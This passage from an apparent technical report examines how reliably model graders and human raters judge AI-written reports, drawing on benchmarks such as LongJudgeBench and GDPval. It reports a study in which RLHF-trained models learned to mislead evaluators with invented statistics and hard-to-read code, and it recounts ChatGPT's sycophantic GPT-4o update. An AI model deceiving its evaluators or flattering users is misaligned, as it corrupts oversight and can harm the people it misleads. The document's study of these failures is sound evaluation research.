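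Length bias has at least two sources. A longer report contains more material to count towards a criterion, and a grader trained on human choices can also learn the bias from them. In the pairs of short stories that Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected for *LitBench*, the more popular story was the longer one 65% of the time. A grader trained on pairs like these strongly preferred the longer story. The researchers removed pairs until the more popular story was shorter as often as it was longer. A developer with an off-the-shelf grader can't rebalance its training data, but can compare versions of similar length and check whether marks rise with word count.

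A lenient grader bunches scores near the top of the scale. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced DualGraph, a research agent that keeps a map of what it knows alongside its outline. On one benchmark, a model grader gave three versions of the agent 99.95, 99.98 and 99.99 for depth. Scores this close to the maximum can't show whether the next revision goes any deeper.

Model graders may be lenient partly because developers train chat models to be agreeable, and partly because a fluent report seldom has a flaw obvious enough to force a low mark. The usual remedy is to spell out what each mark requires and when to lower it. For example, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) told their grader of investment reports in *Deep FinResearch Bench* to lower the mark for depth to "fair" if a report only summarised information and never tested its assumptions with numbers.

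A grader may also favour text like its own, plausibly because such text is easy for it to predict and it rates predictable text as better written. This matters when one model both writes the reports and grades them. The usual remedy is to use a grader from another developer or to combine the verdicts of several graders.

Using model graders from different companies won't remove bias if the graders share the same tastes. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judge advertising ideas. All three often ranked OpenAI's o3 near the top, whereas advertising professionals ranked it near the middle. Self-preference can't fully explain this, because the Anthropic and Google graders also ranked o3 highly.

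### What LongJudgeBench found

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench to test graders on long documents. It has 1,944 grading tasks, and the documents average about 9,250 tokens. The correct verdicts come from people, and the tasks come from six datasets:

- **Plain-text research reports.** Three experts scored 200 reports in Chinese for coverage, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions.
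- **Formatted research reports.** At least two annotators scored each of 640 documents, in Chinese or English, for structure, presentation and bias. They did not check every fact.
- **Scientific surveys.** Two computer scientists ranked four surveys on each of 41 topics, once for structure and once for content. One survey in each set was by human authors.
- **Creative writing.** Professional evaluators chose between 263 pairs of similar length.
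- **Worked answers.** Annotators marked the final answers of 316 long pieces of reasoning as correct or incorrect.
- **Systematic reviews.** Eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology compared 90 pairs of AI-written medical reviews for insight.

The eight graders were seven models, one of which ran both with and without extended reasoning. Each graded with no aid, with only a rubric, with only a reference such as an expert's report or the correct answer, and with both. The table shows their average accuracy.

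| Task | Format | Alone | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text research reports | Score | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| Formatted research reports | Score | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Scientific surveys: structure | Rank | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| Scientific surveys: content | Rank | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| Creative writing | Compare | 58% | 58% | – | – |
| Worked answers | Correct or not | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
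| Systematic reviews | Compare | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

The average was 56% across all models and settings. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67%. Each dataset uses only one format, so the results don't show which format works best.

A rubric improved the accuracy of all eight graders on plain-text research reports, lowered it for all eight on systematic reviews, and made almost no difference on creative writing. The drop on systematic reviews was small, about 4 points on average, but a rubric might also lower accuracy on the synthesis agent's work, which resembles both research reports and systematic reviews. One possible reason for the drop is that graders lack the medical knowledge to recognise insight, even when the rubric lists it as a criterion.

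References helped most with worked answers, where they show whether the answer is correct. Adding a rubric to a reference often made graders less accurate. When graders judged the structure of scientific surveys, either one alone raised accuracy to just over 60%, but using both lowered it to below 50%. Longer prompts may be part of the reason, because they may have led graders to give no verdict more often, which Chen and colleagues counted as an error.

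Graders did worse on longer documents in three of the datasets, but not on creative writing, where some did better, so length alone doesn't explain the low scores.

Chen and colleagues describe two research reports that Qwen3-Max scored much higher than people did. For the first, the user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered the software in detail, but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and people gave it 5.87. For the second, the user had asked about a new protocol, but the report mainly described a different one with a similar name. Qwen3-Max treated the two protocols as the same and gave the report 8.85, while people gave it 5.37.

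A grader can also give high quality marks to poorly sourced reports. Haque and colleagues' grader gave Gemini's investment reports the highest average quality mark among four research agents, 2.31 out of 4, but a separate check found that the cited sources supported only 70% of the reports' claims. OpenAI's reports scored 2.02, with 86% of their claims supported. The quality criteria did not require the grader to open the sources, so it could not tell whether they supported the claims. A loop that uses such a grader still needs a separate citation check.

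A stronger model is not always a better grader. GPT-5.2 was the best judge of worked answers without a reference, scoring 71% against 62% for the next best model. But it averaged 48% across the benchmark's four settings, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B averaged 58%. Turning on extended reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's average to 53%. More capable models have come out since, so the exact figures may be out of date, but the results are still a reason to test a new model as a grader before relying on it.

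All of these figures measure *instance-level agreement*, which is agreement about particular outputs. A loop mainly needs *system-level agreement*, which is agreement about which version of the agent is better on average. Averaging makes a weak grader more useful, but at a high price. Suppose the candidate really is better on a share w of tasks, and the grader picks the better report with probability p. The candidate's measured win rate is then

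wp + (1 − w)(1 − p),

which means that its measured lead over 50% is only (2p − 1) times its true lead. If the candidate is better on 60% of tasks and the grader is right 60% of the time, the measured win rate is 52%. The lead has shrunk from 10 points to 2, so the developer needs about 25 times as many tasks to detect it with the same confidence. Even that assumes that the grader's errors are random.

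### How ties affect accuracy

Several of the accuracies in the table are below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, partly because graders sometimes give two reports the same score. Chen and colleagues count a verdict as correct only if it matches people's preference exactly. If people gave two reports 7.2 and 7.4 and the grader gave both 7, the verdict counts as wrong. A grader that gives equal scores to 30% of the pairs that people scored differently, and ranks 70% of the rest correctly, has an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

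Rank correlation can help distinguish a grader that often fails to separate documents from one that ranks them in reverse. On formatted research reports, GPT-4o-mini working alone had an accuracy of only 35%, but its marks had a rank correlation of 0.35 with people's marks. It tended to put reports in the right order but often failed to separate them. On the content of scientific surveys, GPT-5.2 with a rubric had an accuracy of 20% and a rank correlation of −0.34, so it tended to rank the surveys in reverse.

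Ties probably also explain some of the improvement from rubrics on plain-text reports, because a grader that combines marks for several criteria gives finer scores and so fewer ties. With a rubric, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 38% to 69%, though its scores already correlated positively with people's without one. Rubrics also improved the order in which graders ranked the reports, raising the average rank correlation across the eight graders from 0.37 to 0.49.

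In a self-improvement loop, a tie is usually less harmful than a wrong verdict, because a cautious gate keeps the current version when the grader reports a tie. A grader that ties too often will still miss real improvements. Exact-match accuracy penalizes ties and wrong verdicts equally, so developers should look at the tie rate and the error rate separately.

### Why validation studies disagree

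Researchers often defend a model grader by reporting how often people agree with it. That rate depends heavily on the task they give those people.

Shi and colleagues showed five people with research experience the grader's scores and reasons for 254 criteria, drawn from ten reports. The participants could read both the report and a reference report. They marked each score and its reasons, taken together, as reasonable or unreasonable. Overall, they marked 97.5% as reasonable, and all five did so for 88.6% of the criteria.

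That the five participants found the grader's scores reasonable is weak evidence that they would have given the same scores themselves. Scores of 7 and 8 may both seem reasonable, yet the difference could decide which version of an agent is kept. A fluent explanation can also persuade a reader who would otherwise have noticed a problem. The participants agreed with one another very closely, but all had seen the same verdict and explanation first. The study does suggest that the grader made few glaring mistakes.

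Agreement was lower when people graded the work themselves. Haque and colleagues had eight finance experts grade 32 investment reports on four qualities, using the same guidance as the model graders. Each expert took tens of hours to grade a single report. They then compared how the experts and each model graded pairs of reports.

| Grader | Agreement on pairs | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
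| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 0.15 |

Agreement with the experts varied by almost 50 points between models, even though they graded the same reports with the same guidance. GPT-5's 80% may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose it as their grader after seeing that it did best on this sample. Ties in the models' marks may also have affected agreement. Gemini's correlation was not far below GPT-5's, but its agreement on pairs was much lower. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts on none of the pairs of Perplexity's reports, and the paper gives no correlation for them. Both would happen if it had given all of those reports the same mark.

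Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tested GPT-5.5 as a grader of reports that an automated research system had written about its own experiments. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each chose the better of two reports using the same criteria as GPT-5.5, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

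A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. Suppose each expert independently picks the more popular report 70% of the time. Two experts will then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, the same rate as in the study. A grader that always picked the more popular report would agree with an individual expert 70% of the time, so under this assumption 68% is close to the best possible result.

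The sample was small, though. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. GPT-5.5 matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

The independent studies are much more useful for setting up a gate because they test the decision the gate depends on. The 97.5% figure could support using a grader to explain faults to a developer, but it doesn't show that the grader can choose between two good reports. To check a grader, a developer should therefore ask people for their verdicts before showing them the model's, and measure how often people agree with each other on the same reports.

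### Fiction and advertising

The quality of creative work depends partly on the taste of a particular audience, and a grader can learn that taste from the audience's choices. Fein and colleagues tried this with short stories written in response to prompts on a Reddit forum. They paired stories and treated the one with more upvotes as better. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. They trained graders on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 pairs of later stories, which averaged about 550 words.

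The best model without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time. Smaller open models managed only 56–60%. The best trained graders reached 78%, although they used models of no more than 12 billion parameters. One kind gave each story a score, and learned to widen the gap between the popular story's score and the other's. Its training loss was

−log σ(r_popular − r_other),

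where r is a story's score and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Another kind read both stories and simply answered "A" or "B". It did about equally well, but when the researchers trained it to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell to 72%. Reasoning that helps with mathematics may be a distraction when the question is which story people enjoyed.

Careful selection of the training pairs mattered more than their number. A small grader trained on 395,000 pairs, chosen without regard to when the stories were posted, levelled off at 65%. With about a million pairs chosen with regard to date but not length, it levelled off at 70% and had a strong tendency to rate longer stories higher.

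The trained graders learned the preferences of one forum, where popular stories often had a twist or a joke. Fein and colleagues also asked 46 people in the US and UK to compare new stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and report that the participants' choices supported the trained grader's rankings. But each comparison paired the story the grader had ranked best for a prompt with the one it had ranked worst. A self-improving agent usually has to choose between versions that are much closer in quality.

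LongJudgeBench's 58% on creative writing is lower than these results, but its task is different. The pieces are longer, and the dataset excludes those with grammatical or factual errors, so graders have to rely on style, originality and emotional effect.

Bhat and colleagues tested system-level agreement in advertising. They asked 678 advertising and marketing professionals to compare short ideas that 16 models had written for 100 brands, and used the 11,012 votes to rank the models. Three model graders then judged the same pairs, each using three different sets of instructions. A grader's choice counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two ideas was reversed. Otherwise, the pair counted as a tie.

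The rank correlations between the graders and the professionals ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, depending on the grader, the instructions and the kind of idea. Agreement was usually highest on "wild ideas", which were meant to provoke discussion. No set of instructions was best in every case. For ordinary campaign ideas, Claude Sonnet 4's correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.24 when the instructions of a general creativity test replaced those of an advertising strategist. For short insights about a brand's customers, the same change raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.17 to 0.52.

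Some of this variation is probably noise in the human ranking. The strongest model beat the weakest in only about 61% of comparisons, so most of the models were nearly equal. If the votes were evenly spread, each model had about 460 votes for each kind of idea, which gives its win rate a typical error of more than 2 percentage points. That is enough to change the order of models with similar win rates. The low correlations therefore show that graders become unreliable when versions are nearly equal, but they don't prove that the graders judge quality poorly in general. An incumbent and a candidate with one changed instruction will often be nearly equal.

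Bhat and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the same models for originality on standard tests of more general creativity, such as inventing new uses for a familiar object. On three of these tests, its marks correlated with the professionals' ranking at only 0.13 to 0.33.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

Many self-improvement loops are built on the assumption that judging work is easier than producing it, which is plausible for some tasks. Solving a large sudoku can take an hour, but checking a completed one takes a minute. A reader might also notice that a synthesis contradicts itself without being able to write a better one.

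Model graders are much less reliable when they have to know the answer themselves. On LongJudgeBench's worked answers, graders were right 82% of the time when they were given the correct answer and 55% of the time when they were not. These questions were unusually hard, since they came from a set on which strong models often disagreed. But the gap shows that much of the difficulty was in finding the answer rather than reading the response. If the synthesis agent doesn't know that a trial's control group also received the treatment, it will probably miss the error both when writing the report and when grading it.

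*S³Gym* (2026) tests agents that judge their own work, using seven text-based games instead of writing. At each step, the agent chooses a move and predicts how many points it will earn. A program calculates the true score but hides it from the agent. The agent's predicted scores go into its record of past games, which it uses to try to play better. The table covers seven models and 116,117 moves. Agreement means that the agent's score and the program's score match on whether a move earned points.

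| Game | Agreement | Agent wrongly expected points | Agent wrongly expected none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| Snake | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| Tetris | 85% | 15% | <1% |
| Nullify (arithmetic) | 83% | 17% | <1% |
| Minesweeper | 82% | 6% | 12% |
| Trust (strategy against an opponent) | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| Chess | 50% | 37% | 14% |

In five of the seven games, the agents were more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. Judging was hardest when the result depended on an opponent's hidden strategy or on the exact positions of many pieces. Some of the high figures overstate how well the agents judge, because many moves earn nothing and an agent can often be right by predicting that. In Plants vs. Zombies, the agents usually knew whether a move would earn points but badly misjudged how many.

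These agents scored each move before seeing its result, which is harder than reviewing finished work. The test is closer to asking an agent to write a report and rate it in the same step. An agent that rereads its report with the sources open might judge it more accurately.

More accurate judging did not lead to better play, either. *S³Gym* compared how accurately agents judged their moves during each stretch of practice with how much their scores improved at the next test, and found a correlation of −0.01 across all the games. An agent may correctly recognise a good move without learning anything useful from it.

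Training on self-judged experience had mixed results. The researchers repeatedly trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on its own games, keeping moves it had scored highly and removing or correcting those it had scored poorly. In the trust game, its test score rose from 0 to as high as 30. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first round of training and stayed there for all 19 rounds. Bad self-judgements may have caused the drop, but the model may also have learned habits that worked only under the easier rules it practised with.

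## What human ratings can and cannot settle

People make mistakes when they rate reports, and they don't all want the same thing from one, yet studies of model graders usually treat human verdicts as the right answer. How far a developer can trust a rating depends mostly on who gives it and how long they spend on it. An education researcher might take an hour over two syntheses on class sizes and notice that one leaves out the main trial. A paid rater without that background might take three minutes and judge whether the argument seems sound. An ordinary user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down costs the developer almost nothing and mostly records whether the answer pleased the user.

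### Experts ranking research reports

ScholarQA-CS2 scores reports automatically by averaging four citation and coverage measures. Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested how well this score matches expert opinion. They recruited five experts through the freelance platform Upwork, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, and paid them $31 an hour on average. For each question, an expert read reports from three research systems and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals. The researchers asked the experts to judge by their own preference and allowed ties. Each comparison took 45–50 minutes, so it cost about $25.

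The reports came from six systems. The 200 questions produced 600 pairwise judgements, and two experts did every comparison. At the average time and pay, that is about $10,000 of expert work.

Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. The automatic score matched the experts on 51.6%, and agreement ranged from 51.5% to 57.1% in a rerun with six different model graders. The score therefore agreed with an expert almost as often as a second expert did. This is only limited reassurance, because the experts often disagreed with each other.

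Ties explain much of the disagreement between experts. The 55.0% figure counts a pair as a complete disagreement when one expert picks a winner and the other calls a tie, even if the first saw only a slight difference. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit. But half credit on the remaining 45% of pairs could add at most 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. Full credit could produce 82.9%, in which case the experts picked opposite winners on about 17% of pairs, and only one of them called a tie on another 28%. Most of their disagreements would then be about whether a difference mattered, rather than which report was better.

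To compare rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which is roughly

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

The automatic score's correlation with the experts was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for individual reports. If there were no ties, the score would have ordered about 70% of pairs of systems and 62% of pairs of reports the same way the experts did. On pairs where the experts agreed, the correlations were 0.60 for systems and 0.36 for reports.

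Removing one system, Elicit, raises the system-level correlation from 0.40 to 0.70. The automatic score ranked Elicit second of the six systems, while the experts ranked it fifth. The researchers had put all the reports into one format to keep experts from favouring a familiar style, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports look worse. Six systems make only 15 pairs, so one misplaced system can change the correlation a great deal.

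### When the expert knows the subject better

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether experts agree more with the automatic score when they know the topic well. In the "near-expert" test, four of the experts each judged reports on five questions close to their own field. In the "deep-expert" test, all five experts wrote questions about research they knew intimately, then judged the resulting reports. They marked each report on the four measures as well as ranking the reports overall, which raised the time for a three-way comparison to 90 minutes.

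| What the expert judged | Agreement with the automatic score: near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance of paragraphs | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The researchers conclude that a model grader resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert, but the evidence is thin. The two tests had 60 and 75 pairs, so the 7.7-point difference in the first row is about the size of ordinary sampling error. The tests also used different questions, and one of the systems was different.

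A follow-up on relevance is more convincing. The experts reviewed 151 passages where they and the grader had disagreed, and could read the grader's reasons when available. Near-experts and deep experts kept their own verdict about equally often, in 15–17% of cases. But near-experts were more likely to switch to the grader's verdict, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. The near-experts may have learned from the explanations or accepted them too readily, and a developer who shows raters a model's reasoning can't easily tell which.

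The study also shows that an overall preference is a poor check on any single measure. Near-experts' overall preferences matched the automatic coverage score on only 25.0% of pairs. When they judged coverage directly, agreement was 58.3%. To check whether the coverage grader works, a developer needs to ask the experts specifically about coverage.

Human ratings can test a grader's citation checks only if both cover the same claims. Hwang and colleagues first had each expert choose five to eight central claims from a report, but these were often not the claims the grader had checked. They then gave 15 researchers in AI and language processing a fixed set of 80 claims with their citations. The grader's verdicts matched the researchers' in 69% of cases on whether a claim had full support, and in 75% on individual citations. Without Elicit's claims, which the researchers often found confusing,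 the figures were 75% and 81%.

In 85% of the disagreements, the grader rated a claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. This one-sided error is worse for a self-improvement loop than random error, because a candidate could gain points that a careful reader would never give by attaching loosely related sources to its claims.

### Choosing between two similar versions

The study's most useful result for a self-improving agent is in the appendix, where Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement separately for systems close in quality and systems far apart.

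| Systems compared | Experts agree with each other | Automatic score agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The two best systems were the institute's own research agent and a variant built on a small fine-tuned model, so comparing them is reasonably similar to comparing a current agent with a proposed replacement. The automatic score agreed with experts on 83.7% of pairs when one system was clearly better, but on 43.4% when the systems were close. A developer who validated the grader on pairs with a clear winner would greatly overestimate how well it works on close pairs.

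Developers should validate a grader on the kinds of pairs it will have to judge. For the synthesis agent, they should show experts pairs of reports drawn from the incumbent and recent candidates, including candidates that the gate rejected. Pairing a good report with a deliberately damaged one is easier, but it mainly tests whether the grader detects obvious faults.

A few expert judgments can't settle a close comparison. If two experts often disagree about a pair, the result may depend on which expert the developer chose. The developer needs enough tasks to detect a small average difference, and the cost grows quickly. If comparing two reports takes half an hour, two experts judging 40 pairs would need 40 hours, or $1,240 at the rate in this study. A developer whose loop proposes ten candidates a day can't afford that for each one, but could pay for it once a month to check the automatic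 grader, or before releasing a version to users.

The experts' ratings and the automatic score can agree only weakly on individual reports and still agree on which version of an agent is better. Both ranked the institute's main agent above its variant, though a single matching result could easily be luck.

### Would a client accept the work?

Asking evaluators a simpler question can make their verdicts more consistent. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis, each with the work a professional delivered for it. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. Evaluators compared an AI agent's files with the professional's and decided whether a "reasonable client" would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. Three evaluators judged each deliverable by majority vote.

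The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project. They found that a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Overall verdicts were also fairly quick, taking 11.4 minutes on average, because one serious fault is enough to reject a deliverable.

Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of these verdicts, but that figure is weak evidence of how well they judged borderline work. In the original tests, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of projects, so nearly every verdict was a rejection. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94.2% of the time. Many of the rejections were probably easy, because 35.7% of deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files.

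Agents now succeed much more often. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports acceptance rates of 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for the earlier Claude Fable 5.1. Two evaluators who each accepted 41% of the work at random would agree only about 52% of the time, so an agreement figure would now be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

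If an agent improves from producing a corrupted file to producing a nearly acceptable floor plan, evaluators still reject its work. To detect such progress, evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, judging which was closer to acceptable or, if both were acceptable, which was better. Each comparison took 17.4 minutes on average, and agreement fell to 56.9%, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three possible answers.

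The 56.9% agreement rate is almost the same as the experts' 55.0% on research reports, and here too most disagreements involved a tie. Evaluators picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. Counting a tie against a win as half an agreement would raise the rate to about 75%. Agreement rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies count ties the same way.

The researchers converted the comparisons into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The six agents scored between 411 and 509, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. The top agent would therefore beat the bottom one about 64% of the time, a difference that is hard to see in acceptance rates of 2.5% and 0.8%.

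### Blind comparison with a professional's work

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses more specialised judges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled AI and human deliverables. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because some models had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

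Reviewing a task was easier than doing it, but an expert's first review still took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86, roughly a quarter of the 404 minutes and $361 needed to do the work from scratch. Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three experts graded each one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

To measure agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a score of 1 if the AI's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's was better. The agreement between two scores H₁ and H₂ is

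1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

so a tie against a win counts as half. On this measure, experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. Both figures were lower for stronger models, whose work was harder to tell from a professional's. The grader also did worse on capable OpenAI models, possibly because it favoured answers like its own. OpenAI made the grader public but still recommended human experts.

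A single expert's verdict can be uncertain. When the researchers gave other experts GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's work, 23% of the new ratings favored the AI's version. About 29% called the work bad or catastrophic, and the most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human's. A simple count of losses gives a slightly thin report the same weight as a dangerous one. A self-improvement loop would benefit from asking experts how serious a fault is as well as which version they prefer.

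Blind comparison can still detect an ordinary improvement to an agent. GPT-5 often lost because of poor formatting, so the researchers prompted it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. This eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and experts' preference for its work rose by 5 percentage points. That increase doesn't show that GPT-5's reasoning improved.

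In the original 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with professionals. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. As these rates approach 100%, comparisons with professionals become less useful, because two models can both beat the professional and still differ in quality. Comparing the models directly avoids this problem. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives Elo scores of 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5 on a version called GDPval-AA v2. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5.6 Sol would beat GPT-5.5 about 81% of the time. These scores don't show how often either model matches a professional.

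Experts are expensive, so researchers are tempted to replace them with models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval tasks, and reports that this model and two other small models gave the same verdict 72.3–77.2% of the time. Agreement among the models does not show that they agree with experts.

### Non-experts and convincing mistakes

Raters without specialist knowledge are cheaper and easier to find than experts. They can judge whether an explanation is clear to a non-specialist, which an expert may find hard. They are less reliable at judging whether it is true, and training an AI system on their approval can make them even less reliable at this.

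Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on reading questions and programming problems in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, though an automatic reward usually stands in for the people during training. For the reading questions, the model chose between two answers about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

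They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes and earned $3 for a correct verdict or $1.50 for a wrong one. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted | People's overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
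| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were barely more correct. After the first kind of training, readers judged whether answers were correct less accurately than chance. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes both before and after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

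The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. In the reading task, they invented statistics or picked quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer, and they contradicted themselves less often. In programming, the code became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which faulty programs often passed. As a check, the researchers also trained models on whether the answers were correct. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

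Better ratings might not have solved the problem. The people whose judgements were used to train the first reward model had no time limit, yet training on that reward model produced the largest rise in errors. But the experiments used small models with about 7 billion parameters, and the final evaluators had only a few minutes, so the results don't show how often an expert with an hour and the original sources would be fooled. Wen and colleagues warn that a developer who spot-checks a few answers may be misled in the same way as the raters.

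For the synthesis agent, the equivalent would be a confidently worded paragraph that quotes a real sentence from a trial but misinterprets it. A non-expert can open the source and confirm that the sentence exists, but may not know that the next page qualifies it. Giving raters more time, the relevant passage and a narrower question should help, but makes the ratings more expensive.

### Ordinary users and the GPT-4o update

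Seven months after those experiments, OpenAI had a related problem in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o that finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

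OpenAI's review before launch worked much like a regression gate. Most of the automatic evaluations looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the formal evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

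By Sunday 27 April, this had clearly been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests looked good.

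The A/B test was designed to measure whether users liked the new version when they rated it, and they probably did. But a person who has just received welcome encouragement is badly placed to judge whether the answer was good for them. Similarly, someone who asks the synthesis agent whether smaller classes work may prefer the report that confirms what they already believed. Unless they read the studies, they can't tell which ones the agent left out.

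User feedback is still useful for finding faults. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer can collect the reports that got a thumbs-down, have an expert look for the cause, and add the fault to the rubric. Experts then spend their time on reports that are likely to have faults. This is safer than rewarding the agent for every thumbs-up, because the agent gains nothing directly from pleasing the user.

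### Is disagreement noise or a difference in taste?

Two experts may disagree about a pair of reports because one missed something or because they want different things, and each cause needs a different remedy.

If disagreement is mostly noise, the remedy is more votes. Suppose one report really is better and each expert independently picks it 70% of the time. A majority of three will pick it with probability

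0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.78,

and a majority of five with probability 0.84. This is the reasoning behind the three votes in the Remote Labor Index. It also fits the finding from Hwang and colleagues that the automatic score did better on pairs where both experts agreed, matching them 62.4% of the time instead of 51.6%. But pairs on which experts agree are probably also easier, so this result doesn't prove that the other verdicts were mistakes.

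Hwang and colleagues think much of the disagreement is real. They compared each expert's overall rankings with the marks that expert gave for relevance, coverage and citations. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another expert gave much more weight to whether citations fully supported the claims. Careless reading alone wouldn't produce a different pattern for each person. But five experts are too few to show how common each pattern is, and with so few comparisons per person, some of the variation must be chance.

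Averaging ratings can do harm when raters disagree because they need different things. For example, 60% of the synthesis agent's readers might be policy advisers who want two pages, and 40% might be researchers who want every study and its limitations. A large enough panel of these readers will vote for the shorter report in each pair. Collecting more votes makes that result more certain without making the short report any better for the researchers. A loop that follows the majority will keep shortening the reports until the agent is useless to the researchers.

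Developers can reduce this problem by telling raters whose needs to consider. Mazeika and colleagues asked raters to think as a reasonable client would, so that their personal tastes would matter less, whereas Hwang and colleagues asked for personal preferences. The client instruction probably makes ratings more consistent. But it relies on someone's judgment of what a reasonable client wants, and collecting more ratings can't check that judgment.

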